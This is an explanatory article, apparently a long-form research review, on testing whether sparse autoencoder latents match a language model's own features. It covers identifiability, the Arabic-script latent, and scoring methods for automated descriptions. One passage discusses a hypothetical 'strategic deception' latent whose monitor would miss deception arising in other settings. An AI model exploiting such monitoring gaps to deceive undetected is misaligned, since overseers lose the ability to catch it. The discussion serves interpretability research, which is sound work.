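# How to tell whether a sparse autoencoder's features are the model's own

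## What it would mean for a learned feature to be the model's own

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each signal as a weighted sum of a few patterns drawn from a dictionary that may hold millions. Many of these patterns are easy to name because they appear mainly in one kind of text, and researchers often treat them as concepts that the language model itself has. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) described SAEs and their close relatives as the field's most popular way of breaking a network into parts without labelled data.

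A pattern can be easy to name even if the language model doesn't compute with it. It is hard to tell whether it does, partly because "feature" has several meanings and each needs its own test.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point inside the network are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's step, leaving out normalisation, as

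hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ is the stream after layer l and h′ₗ is the stream once attention has added its part. At any depth, then, the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever a layer adds also stays there until some later component cancels it, whether or not anything downstream reads it.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes a concept as a direction, with the concept's strength given by how far the activation extends along it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ when features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂. Only this last step has to be linear. The strengths themselves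 can depend on the input in complicated ways, as whether a sentence is sarcastic may depend on its words. Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all are), and report counterexamples to the strong version in some models.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a network small enough to inspect. They generated inputs x whose entries, which they called features, were each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh +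 b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when most features were active (nonzero). When features were rarely active, it represented more than two, at angles that made each active feature look like faint activity in others. The ReLU filtered out much of that interference. The same pattern appeared with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

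In this toy network, the columns of W are the feature directions, so anyone can look up the true features. A language model has no such columns to consult, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their results carry over. Researchers still dispute whether superposition correctly describes large models.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a long list, recovering the list is an old mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximate way of attacking it. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes

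z = σ(W(h − b))

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = Dz + b.

Here z has one entry for each unit the SAE has learned, usually far more than h has dimensions. The function σ sets most of these entries to zero. It may be a ReLU or TopK, which keeps only the k largest values. Each column of D is the direction that one unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

Many papers call the SAE's units "features", which assumes they are the model's own before this has been tested. Sharkey and colleagues call them "latents" because "feature" already has several meanings. In that usage, a latent is what the SAE has learned, a feature is a variable the language model is supposed to hold, and the dictionary is the full set of decoder directions.

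Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common training objective as the average over activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, with weight λ. Ω is often the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. Doubling a decoder direction's length and halving the latent's activity lowers this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so SAE designers often fix every direction's length at one. TopK needs no such penalty because it directly limits the number of active latents.

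Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations, so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. Real SAEs fall short of 1, and using their reconstructions can make a model's predictions much worse. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

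### Why a low loss does not guarantee a match

This objective penalizes reconstruction error and active latents, without reference to the rest of the language model. The best dictionary is therefore the one that best balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity on the SAE's training text. Its latents might match the variables the model computes with, but in some simple cases they don't.

Suppose two features have perpendicular unit vectors u and v as their directions and always occur together at the same strength s. Later layers may use them for different purposes. An SAE can represent the activation su + sv with two latents, whose total activity is 2s, or with one latent pointing halfway between u and v, whose activity is √2·s, about 1.41s. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the single latent, whether it counts active latents or sums their activity.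 According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always co-occur.

Even when the dictionary is fixed, the code for an activation can be ambiguous. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) equals 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), but it also equals 1 × (1, 0) plus √2 times the diagonal. Both codes are exact and use two latents each. An L1 penalty is lower for the second (2.41 against 3), regardless of how the network actually produced the activation.

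Some known conditions rule out such ties. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest set of directions in which one is a linear combination of the others. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that each code is unique if the spark exceeds twice the number of active latents. In the example, the spark is three and two latents are active, so the condition fails. The same paper cites a proof that a TopK SAE with zero reconstruction error and exact sparsity satisfies the condition, but the GPT-4 result suggests that zero error is hard to achieve.

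Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, that for some dictionaries every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. This result leaves open how often training produces such a dictionary. They also prove that the latents' activity is nearly unique if the directions active in any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular and the data are varied enough that no two latents always appear together. The merged pair violates the second condition.

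Nelson and colleagues use "identifiable" to mean that two SAEs trained independently would agree, apart from the order and sign of their latents. They call this a prerequisite for finding any ground truth, which seems right, since two dictionaries that differ in other ways cannot both be correct. Agreement alone would not be enough, because the merged latent for u and v could appear in every run.

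Stronger guarantees, including proofs that only the true features minimise an SAE-like loss, rely on assumptions about how the data arose. Nobody can currently check these assumptions directly for a language model, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) sets them aside on the ground that neural representations are too heterogeneous. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), training an SAE on its own shows only that a sparse basis fits the training activations and leaves open whether other bases would fit them too.

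### What "true feature" could mean

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "feature" to mean two different things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction inside the network, from its content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Even when it is clear which one is meant, at least four things could make a feature "true".

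A feature of the model's own could be a factor that generated the data. This is the usual sense in causal representation learning, which studies when hidden variables can be recovered from observations. This definition gives a clear target when an experimenter has built the data from known factors. Natural text has no known list of factors, and a factor that shaped the text, such as the author's age, might leave no trace in a particular model.

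A feature of the model's own could also be a direction that lets us read a concept from the activations. The standard tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) distinguishes using linear structure for measurement, as probes do, from using it to intervene by pushing activations along a direction. Readability is a weak standard. Joshi and colleagues cite 2019 experiments by Hewitt and Liang, in which probes learned to predict randomly assigned labels, and a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not track how much that property matters to the model's task.

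A more demanding sense requires that later layers use the variable. Barez and colleagues include this in their definition, which requires a feature's activation to be both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. They also caution that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, this does not show that the model represents refusal only through that direction.

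In *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, Stefan Heimersheim wants features to be a property of the model's weights, recognisable without access to the full dataset, as they are in the toy network. He proposes giving someone five real SAE latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and asking which are real. The judge may run an individual prompt but not rely on the dataset.

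Heimersheim worries that an SAE may find structure in the text it was trained on that is then mistaken for structure in the model. His example is a language model that has never seen Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. He expects the SAE to learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, even though the model has no direction dedicated to it. Such a latent would count as true in the first sense and probably in the second. It might even meet a crude version of the third, because changing the activations along a direction composed of other features can still affect the output.

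He gives a second hypothetical case with more at stake. An SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk learns a latent that looks like "strategic deception". But the model uses a broader variable, something like "power dynamics", and the deceptive moves in those games just happened to cluster. A monitor built on the latent would miss deception that arises from the same variable in other settings.

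Heimersheim objects to the stronger and very common claim that SAE latents show how the model itself divides up the world, and the burden of proof does seem to fall on whoever makes that claim. He does not object to an SAE missing features that its training text never activated, and his complaint does not apply to people who treat SAEs as useful tools for describing and steering activations. His criterion is hard to apply in practice, because toy networks satisfy it by construction, but for large models his post could only ask that it be met and propose experiments. Most experiments on language models therefore test whether the model uses a feature, as the nearest available substitute.

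### Four claims and a test for each

Lamsiyah and colleagues approach the problem from the side of evidence. They separate four claims that papers about SAEs tend to run together.

Recoverability is the claim that the SAE finds a structure specified in advance. Researchers can test it by generating artificial activations from a known dictionary, training an SAE on them, and measuring the cosine similarity between the directions it learns and the true ones (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular).

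Semantic interpretability concerns the description someone attaches to a latent. A good description yields predictions that could turn out false. If the description is "French text", the latent should be active on French passages that weren't used to write the description, and inactive on similar text that isn't French, such as English prose full of French names. A set of the latent's strongest examples is weak evidence for a description, because the same description may fit many other latents equally well.

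Mechanistic faithfulness is the claim that an explanation names computations the unmodified model performs. The usual test begins with an intervention: change a latent's activity from z to z′ and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A detail of procedure makes a large difference. Simply substituting the decoded vector for the activation also throws away everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, and that loss can alter the output by itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error and adding only the intended change:

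h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

The edit is then the cause of any effect, but the effect may not show how the model normally produces its output, because an edit can push activations into states the model never reaches on its own. A null result is also ambiguous, because removing a variable the model uses may change nothing if a second pathway does the same job.

Finally, behavioural utility is success at a stated task, measured against the best simple alternative. On CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a steering direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while one built the same way from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the dictionary. Usefulness also depends on the goal, since this steering is meant to strengthen a language signal that designers of multilingual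 search try to remove.

### A variable that anyone can read and the model ignores

A network with two numbers in its activation is enough to pull these claims apart. Let the activation be (a, b), and let the rest of the network compute

y = w·a + 0·b + c,

where w is not zero. The later weights read a and skip b. Suppose a and b are both non-negative, are zero on most inputs, and vary independently.

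A probe recovers b perfectly, since b is one of the two coordinates. However, setting b to zero on every input doesn't change y. So b is readable and may well be a factor in the data, but no later computation uses it.

If we train an SAE with two latents, a good solution places one on each axis and reconstructs the activation exactly. The latent for b passes the recoverability test, and describing it as "b" predicts its activity on new inputs without error. It is useful as a detector for b, but it is useless for steering y, and any explanation of y that mentions it is false.

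Explained variance does not show whether the network uses a latent. Suppose a has variance 1, b has variance 9, and the SAE has only one latent. If that latent follows b, the SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance, but y no longer responds to the input. If it follows a, the SAE explains 10 per cent, and y is always correct. The training objective favours a latent that follows b. Running the network on the reconstructions, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4, would expose that failure, but it would not expose the idle latent in the two-latent SAE, because that SAE's reconstructions leave y unchanged.

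The case is harder if a and b always occur together at equal strength. As with u and v earlier, the SAE with the lowest loss then has a single latent along the diagonal. Someone who inspects the inputs might label it "b", and the label would predict its activity perfectly. Deleting the latent would also change y, because it would remove a along with b. Both tests would therefore seem to support the label, even though b has no effect on y. Finding this out would require inputs on which a occurs without b, or an edit along b's axis alone.

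## The Arabic script feature: testing a simple description

Nobody can read a language model's variables off its weights, as they can with the two-number network, so it makes sense to start with a latent whose description a computer can check. An early and detailed example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. One of these SAEs has 4,096 latents, and its latent A/1/3450 seemed to be active on Arabic script.

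The researchers tested whether the latent is active almost only on Arabic script, is active on most Arabic script, and makes the model predict more of it. They also checked that no single neuron matches the latent, and they found a very similar latent in a second model trained from a different random start.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) dropped part of this procedure when they studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They stopped checking inputs by rule because the technique does not extend to abstract concepts, but they still examined what is present when a latent is active and tested how the latent affects the output.

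### A rule for recognising Arabic

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's writing systems, puts Arabic characters in blocks of their own. Bricken and colleagues used those blocks to score any string s by a log-likelihood ratio:

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The numerator is the string's probability in Arabic-script text and the denominator is its probability in the whole dataset. By Bayes' rule the numerator equals P(Arabic script | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic script), so P(s) cancels and leaves

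score(s) = log [P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script)].

The researchers set P(Arabic script | s) to 1 if every character in the string s is in an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any character isn't. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. If we use that share for P(Arabic script), an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 in natural logarithms and a string with any other character about −16.4. The rule is therefore close to a yes-or-no test, except for tokens that hold only part of a character. These occur because the tokenizer splits many Arabic letters in two. For a lone fragment, the researchers sampled its occurrences and counted how often it belonged to Arabic script. They then gave each token the highest score of any string that ends with it.

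The rule also makes some mistakes, such as counting a full stop in the middle of an Arabic sentence as not Arabic because other scripts use the same character.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Anthropic's researchers use "specificity" to mean the chance that the described property is present when the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, more than 600 times its share of the training text. The figure is 98 per cent when the latent's activation is above 5, but only 25 per cent when the latent is barely active.

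Bricken and colleagues suggest that the weak activations may be a fault of the SAE, since a latent whose direction is slightly off would behave inconsistently at low levels. They also argue that weak activations matter less, because in a one-layer model a latent's effect on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activity, and most of this latent's total activity falls on Arabic text. That is a fair point about the output, but "Arabic script" is still the wrong description for three in four of the tokens where the latent is barely active, unless the rule itself is wrong about them.

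A/1/3450 does less well on sensitivity, the chance that the latent is active when the property is present. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five examples of "al-", the Arabic definite article. When a letter is split into two tokens, the latent is usually active only on the second. Another latent, A/1/3134, is active on exactly those five articles, and a third, A/1/3399, is active on the first tokens of split letters.

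Machine-learning researchers usually call these two quantities precision and recall:

precision = active tokens that have the property / all active tokens

recall = active tokens that have the property / all tokens that have the property

Suppose a sample of 100,000 tokens contains 130 in Arabic script, which matches the real share, and the latent is active on 100 tokens, 81 of them Arabic. Its precision is 0.81 and its recall is 81/130, or 0.62. (The 100 is invented, because Bricken and colleagues gave a correlation instead of a recall figure.) If we count only strong activations, perhaps 40 active tokens remain, 39 of them Arabic. Precision then rises to 0.98 and recall drops to 0.30. Anyone who quotes one number should therefore quote the other, at the same threshold.

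Plain accuracy would be useless here because a latent that is never active would classify 99.87 per cent of the 100,000 tokens correctly, compared with 99.93 per cent for this latent. Specificity in the medical sense, the share of cases without the property that a test correctly marks as negative, has the same defect. It would be 99.98 per cent in this example.

Two common summaries combine precision and recall. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.70 for the first count. Bricken and colleagues instead reported the correlation between the latent's activity and the rule's output over 40 million tokens, which was 0.74. For a rare property and a latent that is simply on or off, this correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. Even a fairly high correlation like 0.74 could therefore come from perfect precision with a recall of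 only 0.55, though the formula is only a guide here because the real latent's activity is graded.

Later researchers have tended to prefer the separate counts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared ways of scoring a description and found that F1 passed the paper's sanity checks. A popular alternative, correlation computed on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones, failed a check of whether the score falls when a description is too broad. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, reports precision, recall and F1, each averaged over all of an SAE's latents.

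### What the latent does to the output

A latent could fit its description even if the model doesn't use it, like the latent for b in the two-number network. Bricken and colleagues therefore looked at the model's logits, the scores it computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. In a one-layer model, the path from the MLP to the logits is nearly linear, so multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the weight matrices along that path estimates how much the latent raises or lowers each token's score.

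For A/1/3450, most tokens cluster around zero. A second, much smaller cluster lies far to the right and appears to consist of Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them. The SAE's training did not reward this agreement between what activates the latent and what it promotes.

These weights could still be misleading, for instance if the latent were active only where something else had already ruled Arabic out. So the researchers removed the latent's contribution from the activation, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and let the model finish its computation. The model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. Removing the latent had a larger effect where it had been more active. The researchers also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and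 held the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model then produced text that matched the label.

### Would a neuron have done as well?

The SAE does not seem to have merely rediscovered a neuron that already tracks Arabic. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron. The closest match to the latent's activity is a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, only a small part of which is Arabic. The latent's direction draws on many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

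This shows that the SAE revealed something that inspecting neurons one by one would not. It isn't evidence that the direction is the model's own. If anything, a matching neuron would have supported that claim, because neurons are parts of the model.

Templeton and colleagues compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and regarded correlations of around 0.3 between a latent and its best-matching neuron as small. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that 0.3 is far above chance, since the best match in a simulation with random activity was below 0.02.

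### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on three more latents. One is active on DNA sequences, one on Hebrew, and one on base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. The Hebrew rule works like the Arabic one. The DNA rule compares how likely a string is as a random series of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4, with how likely it is given the general frequencies of its tokens. The base64 rule makes the same comparison with 64 characters.

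| Latent | Correlation with its rule | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The rule misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other latents cover the article and the first halves of split letters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent is active on the first halves of split letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a latent of their own |

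Ranking the latents by these correlations would be a mistake, because the rules are flawed in different ways. The DNA rule is too strict. The DNA latent is active on "TGG AGT", which the rule excludes because of the space, and on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", where a sequence is about to begin. In all but two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues displayed, the latent did indicate DNA. The base64 rule is too loose, because almost any unusual string of letters and digits satisfies it.

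If researchers settle disagreements by inspecting each one afterwards, and usually decide in the latent's favour, hardly any result can count against the latent. It is safer to write down the amended description ("DNA, or a sign that DNA comes next") and score it on fresh text.

All four latents are also favourable cases. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose them because their rules were easy to write, and that a latent for text about fantasy games would have no such rule.

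### Why the strongest examples mislead

Without a rule, the quickest way to label a latent is to read the texts on which it is most active. This gives the right label for A/1/3450, but it hides the weak activations, most of which aren't on Arabic text. Researchers knew of this problem before SAEs became popular. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned that people tend to assume the top examples are typical of the unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an earlier language model. On one dataset, the sentences that most activated the neuron suggested that it tracked song titles. On 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Many other neurons behaved the same way.

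To avoid this problem when they rated latents beyond the four favourable ones, Bricken and colleagues divided each latent's range of activity into 11 equal intervals. One of them then scored samples from the intervals without knowing whether each sample came from a latent or a neuron. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, and strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones.

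However, equal intervals don't contain equal numbers of tokens. If 900 of a latent's 1,000 active tokens fall in the lowest interval, an even sample takes only one example in 11 from that interval. The LessWrong post makes this complaint about the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The post points out that Anthropic's own ratings class the median text that activates that work's famous "Golden Gate Bridge" feature as irrelevant to the bridge.

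In a reply to the post, another researcher suggests weighting each token by the latent's activity, since removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less. The researcher concedes that weak activations still matter for tracing how a model computes something, because later steps may use them. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted figures seems the obvious solution, and the counts for A/1/3450 at each level of activity nearly provide both.

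### Testing latents on newly written text

A rule makes sensitivity easy to measure because it finds every instance of the property. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without a rule in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give the model a written description of the latent, since a bad description would make a good latent look insensitive.

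They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on activations from the middle of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6 per cent) were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with about a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000.

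Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini seems to explain few of the failed imitations. People who didn't know where each passage came from compared it with passages that had activated the latent. They rated 79 per cent of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 per cent for genuine activating text. The averages may still be too favourable, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare latents and those that need a long context, which removed 79 per cent of the latents in the million-latent SAEs.

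Text that looks the same to a reader may also differ in a way that the model tracks. The Arabic definite article and the word after it are both Arabic, yet different latents are active on them. Tian and colleagues would not have caught this difference, because they count a passage if the latent is active anywhere in it. Low sensitivity can therefore mean either that a latent is unreliable or that it tracks something narrower than people suppose.

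### One variable or several

There is little doubt that A/1/3450 tracks Arabic script and that the model's predictions depend on it. It is less clear whether Arabic script is a single variable in the model. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a unit has one meaning only if it corresponds to a single variable that the model's computation depends on, and if splitting it further would not improve the explanation. Splitting seems to help for Arabic, since the definite article and the two halves of a letter require different predictions. A direction that blended several such variables would still pass the tests on the output, as the diagonal latent for a and b did.

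Three latents in the same SAE are active on base64, and one of them, A/1/1544, at first seemed to follow no rule. A clue came from the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then found that the latent's strongest examples all contained base64 that decodes to readable text, while none of the strongest examples for the other two did. The label "base64" could have had excellent precision for A/1/1544 without capturing what distinguishes it from the other two. Bricken and colleagues suspect that a small dictionary merges clusters of similar features into broader ones, and they take no position on whether models are really made of features.

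Rules about characters or tokens also cover only some latents. The simplest to check are latents active on a single vocabulary item and its variants. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million latents from five models and found that these are concentrated in the earliest layer. Other latents seem to follow meaning across spellings. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) used Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens in Google's Gemma models, but they activate highly overlapping sets of latents. A rule based on Unicode blocks could not describe these shared latents.

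For such concepts, a language model can judge the text instead of a rule. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to concepts that Anthropic had used to label latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, in work they describe as preliminary. The latents were mostly inactive even on snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. The one for brain sciences, for example, did not activate on a passage about how nerve fibres regrow. As with Arabic, other latents activated on some of the missed text, but Turner and colleagues could not find a combination of interpretable latents that accounted for every clear instance of a concept.

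## Later-layer features: descriptions built from parts

A Unicode rule can determine whether a token is Arabic, but no such rule exists for "a politician's surname". Researchers therefore describe most latents in words and must then check whether the descriptions are right, usually using language models for both steps. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe latents in a small formal language, a middle ground between character rules and free English.

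### A small language for latents

Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to find strings that fit a pattern. A semantic regex can also match by meaning. It has three basic parts, called primitives. `[:symbol color:]` matches only the string "color". `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring". `[:field color:]` matches anything in the category of colors, such as "red" or "blue".

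Modifiers combine the primitives. Two primitives written side by side must follow one another in the text, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes a part optional. A context modifier restricts where a match counts, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

The simplest descriptions look like `[:symbol on:]`, for a latent that is active on the word "on". A computer could check that one as easily as the Arabic rule. A more complex description, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`, is for a latent that is active on a politician's surname after a title. It should match "Senator Clark" but not "Doctor Clark" or "Clark, a senator", so its form suggests which near misses to try. But checking it takes a judge who knows which words are political titles, because the grammar is exact but the categories inside it are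 ordinary English.

Boggust and colleagues developed this language by going through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents. They added a part whenever a pattern recurred, and stopped once they could describe every latent they had examined.

### How a language model scores a description

In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another predicts, from the description alone, where the latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version whose steps are typical.

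They ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to an explainer model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The explainer wrote a short description of the latent. A scorer model then received the description and new passages, and predicted which passages activate the latent. The score measures how well the scorer's predictions match the recorded activations.

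The last step has several versions. In simulation, the oldest, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In detection, the scorer predicts only whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, the human raters judged only how well a description fitted particular passages, not how much other text it would also fit.

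When the explainer was given only the strongest examples, its descriptions missed weak activations, a known problem. Descriptions based on examples from the whole activation range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

### Why 0.9 can mean less than 1 per cent

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. They note that the activating passages make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant contexts. Testing on a balanced sample requires little compute, but it doesn't show how well a description would perform on ordinary text.

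Suppose a scorer using some description picks 90 per cent of the active passages and wrongly picks 10 per cent of the inactive ones. On the balanced test it gets 180 of 200 passages right, a score of 0.9. Now suppose the latent is active on one text in 1,000, and the scorer applies the same description to a million texts.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer predicts "active" | 900 | 99,900 |
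| Scorer predicts "inactive" | 100 | 899,100 |

Of the 100,800 texts that the scorer picks, the latent is active on 900. The description's precision is therefore about 0.9 per cent. In general, if p is the share of texts on which the latent is active, s the description's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate,

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

For a latent active on one text in 10,000, the same description has a precision of 0.09 per cent.

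Here the description is used to detect the latent's activity, whereas in the Arabic example the latent was the detector. Low precision therefore means that the latent is inactive on most text that fits its description, as Anthropic's latent for brain sciences seemed to be.

A balanced score can also rank two descriptions in the wrong order. A narrower description with 60 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent scores only 0.80 on the balanced test. But at a base rate of one text in 1,000, its precision is 38 per cent, about forty times that of the description that scored 0.9.

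Even a perfect result on the 100 inactive passages would not show that a description is precise. A description with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent has about a one in twenty chance of producing no false positives on them, and at 90 per cent sensitivity its precision would be only about 3 per cent. To measure rates this small, researchers need thousands of inactive passages, or a way to find the ones most likely to produce false positives.

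More text doesn't help if it lacks the cases that would expose the error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the explainer will probably write "the name Tom", and the scorer will give that wrong description a perfect score.

### FADE's four measures

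In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with four that distinguish several ways a description can fail.

To measure clarity, the researchers have a language model write new texts from the description, then compare how strongly the latent activates on these and on random natural texts. They pair every written text with every random one, calculate the share of pairs in which the written text activates the latent more, and report |2 × share − 1|. The score is 0 when the share is one half, as expected by chance, and 1 when the latent's activity separates the two sets perfectly.

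To measure responsiveness, the researchers have a language model rate how clearly natural passages from different levels of the latent's activity express the concept. They drop the borderline passages and compute the same statistic for passages with and without the concept. Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the latent activates strongly only when the concept is present. It is the average precision as the threshold for counting the latent as active is lowered.

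Faithfulness concerns the output. The researchers multiply the latent's activity by several factors while the model writes, and have a judge record the share of continuations that express the concept. With R₀ for the share when the latent is set to zero and R for the highest share at any factor, the score is

max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

One of the paper's examples shows why a single score isn't enough. A latent is active on the expression "under one's belt", but its description is just "belt". Natural passages that activate it strongly contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. A language model asked to write about belts will produce text about clothing, which doesn't activate the latent, so clarity is low. A balanced detection test tends not to penalize this kind of over-broad description.

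Puri and colleagues scored their own descriptions of 1,000 latents from a Gemma 2 2B SAE that has about 16,000. The descriptions averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness, 0.69 for purity and 0.17 for faithfulness. A latent would score 0.17 for faithfulness if the concept appeared in 10 per cent of continuations with the latent off and 25 per cent at the best setting. Even this average may be too high, because taking the best of several settings pushes the score above zero by chance.

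In an SAE with 65,000 latents, clarity fell to 0.46, but Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs score higher. The two results are compatible if latents in larger dictionaries are narrower. A scorer can then recognise the passages that activate them fairly easily, but writing new text that activates them requires a more exact description. Narrower latents would also fit the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in larger dictionaries.

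GPT-4o mini, the small OpenAI model that did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the samples that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept. Its rating errors could therefore account for much of a measured false-positive rate of several per cent.

### What the formal language gains and loses

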